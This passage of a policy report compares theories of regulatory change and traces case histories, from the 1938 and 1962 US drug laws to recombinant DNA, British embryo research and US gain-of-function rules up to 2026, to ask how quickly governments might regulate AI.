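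A comparison of institutions helps with the last of these doubts. Baumgartner and his coauthors (2009) found that, within each country they studied, kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions were harder to reach. Institutions in the same country face the same wars and recessions, so outside events can't easily explain why some change more abruptly than others. More likely, obstacles to decisions hold back small changes until enough pressure builds up for a large one.

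### Ten quiet years

Suppose a country goes ten years without an AI disaster or a capability shock. All three theories imply that its laws would change little, but they differ on what else would happen.

On Kingdon's account, specialists could use the decade to draft powers for an AI regulator, learn which parts legislators reject and try again. Elections can open policy windows, and the United States would hold five congressional elections and at least two presidential ones in that time. The theory therefore predicts that any new law would tend to follow a change of government, and that its text would resemble proposals already in circulation.

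Birkland's results suggest that a decade without incidents would leave AI low on the agenda. It would still matter whether the country gained a community of experts who could explain the first serious incident and propose a remedy, as earthquake engineers could. A decade with several small incidents would probably prepare a government better than a decade with none, since opportunities to change policy tend to arise after repeated experience.

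Punctuated equilibrium predicts that insiders will take small steps, such as slightly increasing budgets and revising guidance, while the mismatch between policy and technology grows. It doesn't predict when a burst of major change will come. If the chance of a burst were 5% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%.

These predictions fit best with the hypothesis that capacity builds up over time and a shock or an election leads governments to use it. They fit poorly with the idea that only shocks matter, because drafts, expert communities and accumulated pressure all affect what happens when a shock comes. But none of the theories implies that anyone will write the drafts.

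American AI policy before ChatGPT offers a partial check. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 AI strategy documents, totalling about 2,300 pages, that the federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Schiff labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, proposals and events it mentioned. Schiff defined focusing events much more broadly than Birkland, including technical advances and AI's performance in games, but still found only 274 mentions, or roughly one every eight pages.

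Officials paid particularly little attention to harm. Forty of the documents mentioned at least one event related to economics, military rivalry or technical progress, while only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Events in the first group made up nearly 96% of all mentions. The documents barely mentioned wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition or crashes of self-driving cars, although all three had been in the news.

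Yet 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics, so the concern existed without the events, though it seldom led to specific proposals. Schiff suggests that some problems, such as inequality, had no technical fix and clashed with the documents' emphasis on innovation, while privacy fared better because engineers seemed able to address it. This matches Kingdon's view of which ideas survive. By 2020 federal agencies had produced many statements of principle on AI ethics but few measures that a legislator could have enacted after a scandal.

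Schiff did all the study's labelling alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The study is also limited evidence about the whole government, because most of the documents came from the executive branch. Scandals may have had more influence on members of Congress, whose hearings and private meetings weren't in the sample.

### Doubts about the theories

Critics can object that people usually identify a policy window only after a law has passed. If "the window was open" just means "the law passed", the theory explains nothing. Birkland's method avoids this circularity by listing comparable events first and then checking what followed. But it can't predict which event will matter, so an adviser who tells a minister to wait for the next window can't say how to recognise it.

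Many crises also change nothing. School shootings in the United States attract a lot of attention but don't often lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to leave less room for its opponents. Many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programmes, so a new law doesn't prove that a government has learned anything. A government could therefore respond to an AI incident within weeks and be no better prepared for the next one.

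The theories may also understate how much policy changes during quiet years. A budget doesn't record a court ruling that makes developers liable for harm, a technical standard that companies adopt, or an agency's decision to apply an old statute to a new product. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that specialist communities keep adjusting policy out of public view. They also cite research in which opposing groups learned from years of dealing with each other and reached substantial compromises. For AI, changes like these could add to governments' technical capacity or widen their legal authority without a visible burst of policy change.

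Legislatures, too, sometimes act early without a disaster. Fehsenfeld (2021) describes a study by Jacobs of ten pension reform decisions in four countries. In many of them, governments imposed short-term costs on voters to keep pensions stable in the long term. Pensions may be an unusually favourable case, because actuaries can count future pensioners decades ahead and tell ministers roughly when the money will run out. Nobody can give ministers comparable figures for when advanced AI will arrive or how much damage it might do.

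## How fast were earlier technologies regulated?

All three theories predict a long wait and then a sudden law. So that the waits can be compared fairly, the table gives the same four dates for every technology: the year of a prominent early warning by experts, the year a harm became widely known, the year a national government adopted a binding rule against that danger, and the year officials began to apply the rule. Medicines and aviation appear twice because Congress legislated on each twice, after different events.

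| Technology | Expert warning | Widely noticed harm | Binding rule | Working enforcement | Years from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested medicines, US | 1933 | 1937 | 1938 | 1938 | 5 |
| Drug trials and approval, US | 1961 | 1962 | 1962 | 1963 | 1 |
| Civil aviation, US | No clear date | 1908 | 1926 | 1927 | Unknown |
| Air traffic control, US | 1955 | 1956 | 1958 | 1959 | 3 |
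| Car design, US | 1930s | 1920s | 1966 | 1968 | About 30 |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973 | None | 1976 | 1976 | 3 |
| Embryo research, Britain | 1971 | None | 1990 | 1991 | 19 |
| Social media, Britain | 2008 | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 | 15 |

The waits for a rule range from one year to about thirty, so there is no typical delay to apply to AI. In every case, officials were applying the rule within two years of its adoption. Often a suitable body already existed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulated American medicines, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded many of the scientists it would restrict, and Britain put Ofcom, its broadcasting regulator, in charge of regulating social media.

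Early enforcement can be weak even when regulators start quickly. According to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, officials took less than two months to start identifying drugs that patients couldn't safely use without a prescription. But the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, says the agency struggled to use its new powers, largely because it found patients' stories of miraculous cures hard to counter.

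### Aviation, cars and social media

The United States had no federal aviation safety law until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, although an army officer died in a crash as early as 1908. The industry had lobbied for the act because it believed aviation couldn't reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards, and no single disaster prompted it. A disaster played a clearer part in the reform of air traffic control. A government study group called for urgent improvements at the end of 1955, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard, and Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958.

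Cars were killing Americans in large numbers by the 1920s, but Congress didn't order federal design standards until 1966, so a lack of visible harm can't explain the delay. For most of that time, officials and manufacturers blamed drivers and offered careful driving as the remedy. Some surgeons who treated crash victims asked for padded dashboards in the 1930s, with little effect. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book in which he blamed the design of the cars, and Congress acted the next year. Scholars often credit Nader, but *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says only that the book "purportedly" led to the rules. The case fits the finding by DeLeo and colleagues that harm has more political effect when people explain it in a way that suggests a remedy.

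The psychologist Tanya Byron warned in a 2008 review for the British government about the risks children faced online. Social media became a national scandal in 2019, when newspapers reported the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and Ofcom began enforcing its main duties in 2025.

### Five years of drafting before the sulfanilamide deaths

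American companies in the early 1930s could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. FDA officials had criticised the law, which dated from 1906, but successive governments ignored them. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first bill to replace the 1906 law, recounts the effort in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* and admits that his role makes him a biased judge. In March 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, gathered a group of officials and lawyers to write a new law. Senator Royal Copeland introduced their bill on 12 June and later admitted that he hadn't read all of it.

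The bill's opponents were unusually well placed. Food, drug and cosmetic firms operated in every congressional district, and newspapers feared losing their advertisements. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. President Roosevelt wanted a new law but gave other measures priority. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying Congress, so it put together an exhibition of products that were legal to sell, including a weed extract that its maker sold to diabetics as a cure. A journalist named the exhibition the Chamber of Horrors.

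The Senate passed the bill in May 1935, after voting 44 to 29 to limit the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in several places at once. The House of Representatives killed it in June 1936, by 190 votes to 70, in a dispute over which agency should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House took no action on it that year.

In the summer of 1937, the Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It shipped the first bottles in early September. Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths on 11 October, and the FDA heard of them three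 days later.

Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the 240 gallons Massengill had made, and with local officials they recovered all but about six. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

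Before the end of the year Copeland introduced a separate bill that required a new drug to be found safe before a company could sell it. The House added a similar clause to the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, a little over eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths.

The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, credits the public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. Cavers thought Congress would have passed some law even without the deaths, but he attributed the new safety clause to them. He also thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, because none of them required companies to prove safety in advance.

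The five years of drafting had therefore produced a nearly finished bill, a determined sponsor and a group of officials who knew the subject, but not the remedy that the disaster called for. Because of that earlier work, Congress could add the missing clause instead of starting again. In Kingdon's account, successful advocates have their solution ready before the crisis, but the advocates in 1937 had only most of one and wrote the most important part afterwards.

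Opponents had also used the five years. In March 1938, months after the deaths, Congress gave control of food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had weaker penalties and had lobbied to keep the job. Apple growers, who feared strict limits on pesticide residues, then persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any one of more than 80 district courts block an FDA regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture preferred keeping the old law to accepting this clause, and House and Senate negotiators softened it only in the last days.

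### Thalidomide and the bill on drug prices

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much. Meanwhile, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, because the manufacturer's safety data were inadequate. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned that the drug was causing severe birth defects. By 1962 Kefauver's bill was losing support. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that he took the thalidomide story to the press that July to revive the bill. Both chambers passed it unanimously on 2 October.

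By then the bill had lost most of its measures on prices and concentrated on safety and effectiveness, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy. Econlib, an economics website, quotes critics who argue that the law had almost nothing to do with thalidomide. They are right about its best-known requirement, that companies prove a drug works, since nobody doubted that thalidomide was a sedative. But the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* points to other provisions the agency wrote with thalidomide in mind. The manufacturer had given the unapproved drug to about 1,200 American doctors, and 17 babies were born with deformities in the United States as a result. The new law put such trials under federal control. It also ended a rule that let companies start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

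### Recombinant DNA

Governments adopted rules for two of the technologies in the table without any disaster. One was recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the summer of 1971, Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, lectured in Sicily on combining DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes about eighty people arguing about the hazards until midnight after the lecture. One reason for concern was that biochemists, who did much of this work, had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

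After further meetings in 1973, Berg's committee published a letter on 26 July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria drug resistance that their species didn't already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene cloning, signed too.

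In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists met for four days at Asilomar in California. They replaced much of the ban with a graded system. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, researchers would plan containment into each experiment and match the precautions to the estimated risk as closely as possible. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines along these lines and made them a condition of its grants. The guidelines didn't bind private companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none.

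By 1982, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that the NIH committee supervising it had less to do. Officials could relax the rules as evidence came in because the NIH could amend its own guidelines without asking Congress.

### Embryo research in Britain

British rules on embryo research took much longer. In 1971 the Medical Research Council, the main public funder of British medical science, refused to pay for Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) without first seeing evidence that the resulting children would be healthy. The refusal slowed the two researchers but didn't stop them. According to *Robert Edwards*, a history of Edwards's work, the American Ford Foundation had already endowed his post at Cambridge. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy in 1978.

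The birth of the first IVF baby resembled a capability shock, since it showed the public that the technique worked and hurt nobody. After initial excitement, the British public became more critical of IVF. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee proposed that scientists should be allowed to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point an embryo can no longer split into twins, and the first trace of the future spinal cord appears.

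Most members of Parliament who spoke about the report opposed any research on human embryos. Enoch Powell, a member from Northern Ireland, introduced a bill to ban it, and in February 1985 the House of Commons backed the bill by 238 votes to 66. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* describes how scientists responded. Three Cambridge researchers whose five-year project the bill would have made partly illegal wrote to members of Parliament and newspapers and allied with groups that campaigned on birth control. The Medical Research Council and the professional body for obstetricians set up a voluntary licensing authority. Scientists also took a new interest in testing embryos for inherited diseases, which gave them a medical benefit to show politicians.

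Powell's bill ran out of parliamentary time. In 1990 Parliament passed a law that allowed licensed research on embryos for up to 14 days and made it a crime to keep one alive in a laboratory any longer. *The embryo as moral work object* argues that the law's new licensing authority was crucial to its passage, because it made scientists answerable to the public. The authority could also build on five years of voluntary licensing.

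In this case the extra years changed what the law contained. If Parliament had legislated in 1985, it would probably have banned the research. Whether that would have been worse depends on one's view of embryos, but the scientists clearly used the time, because they faced a ban. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* records that a US federal ethics board proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock's committee, but Congress never made it law.

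### What made rules possible without a disaster?

Both fields were small, and a small group can agree on a pause and notice if somebody breaks it. The people who knew how to clone genes in 1974 could meet in one conference centre, and the inventors of the method were among those asking for restraint. By contrast, one of the lobbies represented at the hearings on Copeland's bill had about 40,000 members, most of them retail druggists.

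Public funders also had leverage, since few university scientists could work without grants. The NIH could enforce its guidelines through grants it was already paying, and American officials later tried the same approach with gain-of-function research. But a researcher with another source of money can avoid this pressure, as Edwards did.

Commercial stakes were low when scientists accepted the limits, since nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA in 1974. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines appeared, and a similar appeal a few years later would have reached companies that had investors to satisfy. But an industry with money at stake may still ask for rules, as the airlines did. Airline leaders thought safety standards would bring in customers, whereas many drug makers in the 1930s expected stricter rules to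 reduce their sales.

British scientists also faced pressure without a disaster, since they accepted licensing while Parliament was threatening to ban their work. Two cases are too few to show which of these conditions was essential. Frontier AI developers are few, as gene cloners were, but they depend on private investors and already have a great deal of revenue to lose.

### How long do ordinary rules take?

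Most regulations don't follow a famous event, and these give a better idea of an agency's normal speed. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed between 1981 and 2010. The average standard took seven years and nine months, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. More than half of the average time passed before OSHA published a proposal. GAO started counting when OSHA announced that it was working on a standard, so these figures exclude any earlier years in which experts knew of a hazard and OSHA did nothing.

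Officials and outside experts blamed the delays on added procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict review by the courts. Deadlines seem to shorten the process. Congress or a court set timetables for nine of the standards, which took about 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100. Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, so the deadlines can't explain the whole difference.

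According to The Washington Times (2012), auditors told a Senate hearing that OSHA's process for setting standards took about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. OSHA can issue emergency standards, but at the time of the GAO study it had issued none since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble. A government that counted this power as part of its readiness would have overestimated what its officials could do in a crisis.

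Many writers believe rulemaking has slowed. Kaal's *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity* describes a "remarkable slowdown" and attributes it to growing legal and evidentiary burdens. GAO's figures only partly support this, because the average time for a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

Even the rise in the average time OSHA took to finish a standard is hard to interpret. OSHA opened in 1971, so a standard finished in 1985 could have taken 14 years at most, while one finished in 2005 could have taken 34, which holds down the average for the 1980s and makes the rise look larger. The average also leaves out unfinished standards, such as those for silica, begun in 1997, and beryllium, begun in 2000, which makes the rise look smaller. The fall in output is clearer, from 24 standards finished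 in the 1980s to 23 in the 1990s and 10 in the 2000s. But an agency can produce fewer rules without taking longer over each one, and one agency's record can't show whether governments in general have become slower.

### Why measured delays mislead

Historians remember the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters because laws followed them. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, but a list of statutes leaves out the crises that led to no law. Suppose 20 hazards cause a disaster and 5 of them lead to a law, while another 20 cause no disaster and 1 leads to a law. Someone who studies only the six laws will find that five followed a disaster and conclude that disasters bring laws, even though 15 of the 20 disasters brought none.

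Combustible dust is an example of a disaster that did not lead to a rule. In 2003 an explosion of plastic dust killed six workers in North Carolina, and federal accident investigators later recommended that OSHA write a standard. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health and labour law, exploding sugar dust killed 14 people at a refinery in Georgia two years after the recommendation, iron dust killed five in Tennessee three years after that, and nearly six years after the recommendation there was still no standard. The victims were workers in scattered factories, and OSHA had to follow its usual procedure, whereas a bill had already passed the Senate twice when the sulfanilamide deaths occurred.

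The choice of starting date also changes the result. Recombinant DNA rules took five years counting from the argument in Sicily, but less than two counting from Berg's letter. The 1938 drug law took eleven years from the first best-selling book about the industry's abuses, five from Copeland's bill, or eight months from the deaths. The 1962 law took three years from Kefauver's first hearing, but less than three months from the day he called the press. A writer could therefore make governments look slow or quick using defensible dates. The years in the table depend on such choices too, and only differences of a decade or more are large enough to remain under other reasonable starting dates.

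The speed of regulation is also a poor guide to its quality. The FDA approved an average of 46 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year in the following decade, according to Tantibanchachai. Critics blame the law for lost treatments and higher prices, though some of the missing drugs would presumably have been useless. In a 2024 article, the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, said it knew of no study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. A lack of studies doesn't show that the law failed, but it leaves the law's most famous justification unproven after sixty years.

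The testing rules might not have prevented the disaster that prompted them. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* notes that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so tests on them could have found nothing wrong. The paper calls the animal-testing rules of 1938 and 1962 products of panic that made drug development inefficient. Congress didn't drop the general requirement for animal tests until 2022, whereas the NIH began loosening its recombinant DNA guidelines within a few years of writing them.

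## What did two decades of warning achieve in gain-of-function research?

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission. Virologists hope to learn which natural mutations to watch for and which vaccines to prepare. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could copy the method to make a weapon. Officials call research "dual-use" when its results could help both medicine and attackers.

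If extra years help governments anywhere, they should have helped the United States with gain-of-function research. Experts described the danger in 2004, seven years before the experiments that made it famous. Few laboratories did the work, the government paid for most of it, and hardly any company's income depended on it. Similar conditions let biologists and the NIH settle on recombinant DNA rules within three years. In November 2026, 22 years after the 2004 warning, the government was still putting its latest gain-of-function rules into effect.

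| Step | What prompted it | Delay | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board, 2004 | Report by the National Academies | Months | Experts could give advice but not orders |
| First dual-use policy, March 2012 | Bird flu experiments, in the news from November 2011 | 4 months | Agencies searched the research they funded for dangerous projects |
| Policy for universities, September 2014 | The same experiments | 34 months, plus 12 to take effect | Universities had to screen work on 15 pathogens |
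| Funding pause, October 2014 | Accidents at government laboratories that summer | 4 months | Officials identified 18 projects and later exempted 7 |
| Review framework, December 2017 | The funding pause | 38 months | One department reviewed 4 projects |
| Revised policy, May 2024 | Dispute over the origin of COVID-19, from 2020 | About 4 years | Little, because a new president displaced it |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Change of president | Under 4 months | NIH suspended 40 projects |
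| Ban on federal funding, July 2026 | The executive order | 14 months | Suspended projects were still waiting in mid-November |

### A list and a board

In 2001 researchers made a strain of mousepox that could overcome vaccines. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the experiment raised concerns that terrorists might alter smallpox in the same way. In 2004 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, listed seven kinds of experiment that should undergo review before they begin. These included making a vaccine ineffective, helping a pathogen spread and enabling it to infect new species.

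The committee also asked for a permanent group of advisers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The board first met in 2005, and in 2007 it proposed a definition of risky dual-use research and a system for overseeing it. The government adopted neither for almost five years.

Then two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 occasionally infects people but doesn't pass easily between them. Scientists often use ferrets to study human respiratory disease because ferret and human airways are similar, so the result suggested that the virus could evolve to spread among people.

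NIH had funded both experiments, and the advisory board saw them only when the papers were ready for publication. The board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. So after seven years of expert attention, there was still no check at the funding stage, when refusing a grant would have been enough to stop the work. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that researchers voluntarily stopped work on the virus until January 2013.

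The government issued its first policy on dual-use research in March 2012, four months after the story reached the news. Officials could move that fast partly because the board had already defined such research. Under the policy, agencies had to look for seven dangerous outcomes in work on 15 pathogens and toxins.

Universities got their own version of the rules much later. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* describes a February 2013 draft that drew 38 comments. The final rules were released in September 2014 and took effect a year later. They required federally funded scientists working with any of 15 listed agents and toxins to alert their institutions to potential dangers. The list included H5N1, Ebola and smallpox but no coronavirus.

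### A pause after unrelated accidents

In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. The agency also admitted sending out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus.

The accidents made it harder to trust laboratories to contain an altered virus, even though none involved gain-of-function experiments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists who already opposed the riskiest experiments called for a halt until someone had properly assessed the dangers. They had a proposal ready when the problem appeared, like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. In October the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.

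As with recombinant DNA, officials acted through research funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), one NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, and no new law was necessary. Officials exempted seven of the 18 projects. Records of the pause were poor, and the Congressional Research Service couldn't determine for certain which projects had stopped.

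The government paused the research within months of an accident, but then took more than three years to argue over which experiments were worth the risk and decide what should replace the pause. NIH commissioned an independent study of the risks and benefits, and the advisory board reported in 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. HHS turned it into a working procedure that December and lifted the pause.

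### Four projects

Under the 2017 framework, an HHS panel examined a proposal before NIH or another HHS agency funded it. The panel considered the risks, the benefits and whether the researchers could do the work safely. The White House guidance was meant for every department that funded such research, but only HHS developed a review process in response.

HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework, possibly because few scientists propose experiments this dangerous. The framework may also have missed some, since the panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies referred to it. The framework also covered only pathogens already likely to spread widely and cause serious disease, and agencies had to judge in advance whether an experiment would enhance one.

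Nobody outside HHS can easily tell which explanation is right. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS standardise the terms it used to select proposals for review, and publish more about who the reviewers were and how they applied their criteria. HHS did not say whether it agreed, and by December 2025 it had implemented neither recommendation.

Agencies that want research to succeed may also be poor judges of whether to stop it. NIH had funded the ferret experiments and was responsible for identifying similar proposals. The government could have removed this conflict of interest in 2004 by giving that job to somebody else, but waiting longer wouldn't have removed it.

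### COVID-19 and the meaning of "gain"

The pandemic turned a technical question about definitions into a national dispute. NIH had funded a project by the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, on the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. According to the Congressional Research Service, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology inserted the spike proteins of eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. A spike protein helps a virus attach to the cells it infects. The altered viruses could infect human cells.

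After more than a decade of work on definitions, people still disagreed about whether the rules covered this work. Some critics argued that the 2014 pause should have stopped it and that HHS should later have reviewed it. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment hadn't made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied.

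The origin of the pandemic remains in dispute. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority considered a natural origin equally possible. This dispute helps explain why new rules came so slowly after such a large disaster, since people who blamed a laboratory wanted tighter rules while those who blamed wildlife wanted more research on viruses.

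A smaller controversy arose in 2022 after Boston University scientists combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. University officials said the rules didn't apply because the study had no federal funding. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* mentions critics' complaints about this additional gap and about secrecy in how officials made decisions.

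### A policy displaced one day before it began

In May 2024 the White House released a policy that merged the dual-use rules with the review of potential pandemic pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) traces the policy to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies. The policy covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance in many ways but was disappointed that the public wouldn't get detailed information about the risky projects.

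The policy allowed a year to prepare. NIH published its own instructions on 10 January 2025 (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*), and the rules were due to take effect on 6 May. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace the rules within 120 days.

The replacement was due on 2 September 2025 but came almost eleven months late. The order had also required a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. The new policy came out well after that deadline and left the subject to a working group. Before the new policy came out, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

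NIH stopped research faster than the White House wrote rules. Two days after the order, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would no longer accept applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, NIH began suspending existing projects. A Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the 40 were antibody studies not directly connected to a pathogen.

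### What the 2026 ban covers

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July, bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, where earlier policies had only required review. It lists seven forbidden outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, enabling it to resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The 2012 policy had nearly the same list but applied it to 15 named agents, while the new policy covers any microbe or toxin that could cause significant harm to society.

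Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall within the definition. If a project might produce a forbidden outcome, a single review body for the whole government checks that it stays within the rules. This body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no such risk. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and access to new life science grants for up to five years.

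According to the policy, the possible benefits of some research clearly don't outweigh the risks, and nobody should do that research "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the agency's director, calls the policy the first explicit prohibition and presents it as fulfilling a promise to the public. A ban also has a practical advantage over case-by-case review, because reviewers who examine one project at a time may approve each for good reasons and still allow a large total risk.

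The evidence on benefits is too divided to settle whether a ban is right. GAO interviewed eight experts, who were not chosen to be a representative sample. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. GAO's literature review found a similar split. None of the sources identified an outbreak that such research had definitely caused, though one expert believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused COVID-19.

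Estimates of the risk depend on very small probabilities that nobody can measure well. Suppose a line of research could start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If the chance of that is one in a million each year, the research would cause an average of ten deaths a year, and a modest improvement in vaccines could justify it. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the average is a thousand deaths a year. Two scientists who agree about the benefits can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they estimate this chance differently.

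### Too loose or too strict?

Many scientists object mainly to the wording. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who believes the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

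The text supports Lipsitch's point. It bans an experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but allows, with the review body's approval, one that "could potentially" lead to that outcome. An official must therefore guess how likely a result is before anyone has done the experiment. The research must also threaten "significant negative societal consequences". A footnote asks officials to weigh these consequences against the possible benefits for medicines and vaccines, which could let a lenient official approve a great deal of research.

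A strict official could stop ordinary research. To test a vaccine in mice, researchers may adapt a human virus to infect them. This changes the range of animals the virus can infect, which is one of the seven outcomes. Studying how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug may involve making resistant bacteria. Whether these experiments go ahead depends on how officials judge the harm they might cause.

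Microbiologists warn that the ban could leave the country less safe. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease. His organisation represents people whose work the ban affects, but GAO's experts were divided, which shows that others share the concern.

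The complaint about vague wording also dated back to May 2025, when experts told Science that the new executive order's language was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The White House had 14 months, until July 2026, to fix the wording, but it kept most of it. Lipsitch's two verdicts suggest that the policy had become less clear since 2024, even though the government had two more years of experience.

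### Did the new rules start?

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue instructions to universities, though another passage in the policy gives them 180 days for the instructions, which would end in January 2027. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the November deadline and keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements.

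There is no clear evidence that the new system has started. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as a future change on 24 November and the flagged research as paused. However, the list's newest entry is from 16 November, one day before the agencies' deadline, so Harvard may not have updated it. The ban on new funding took effect in May 2025, but 18 months later, on the available evidence, the part of the policy meant to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones had not started.

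### What the years built

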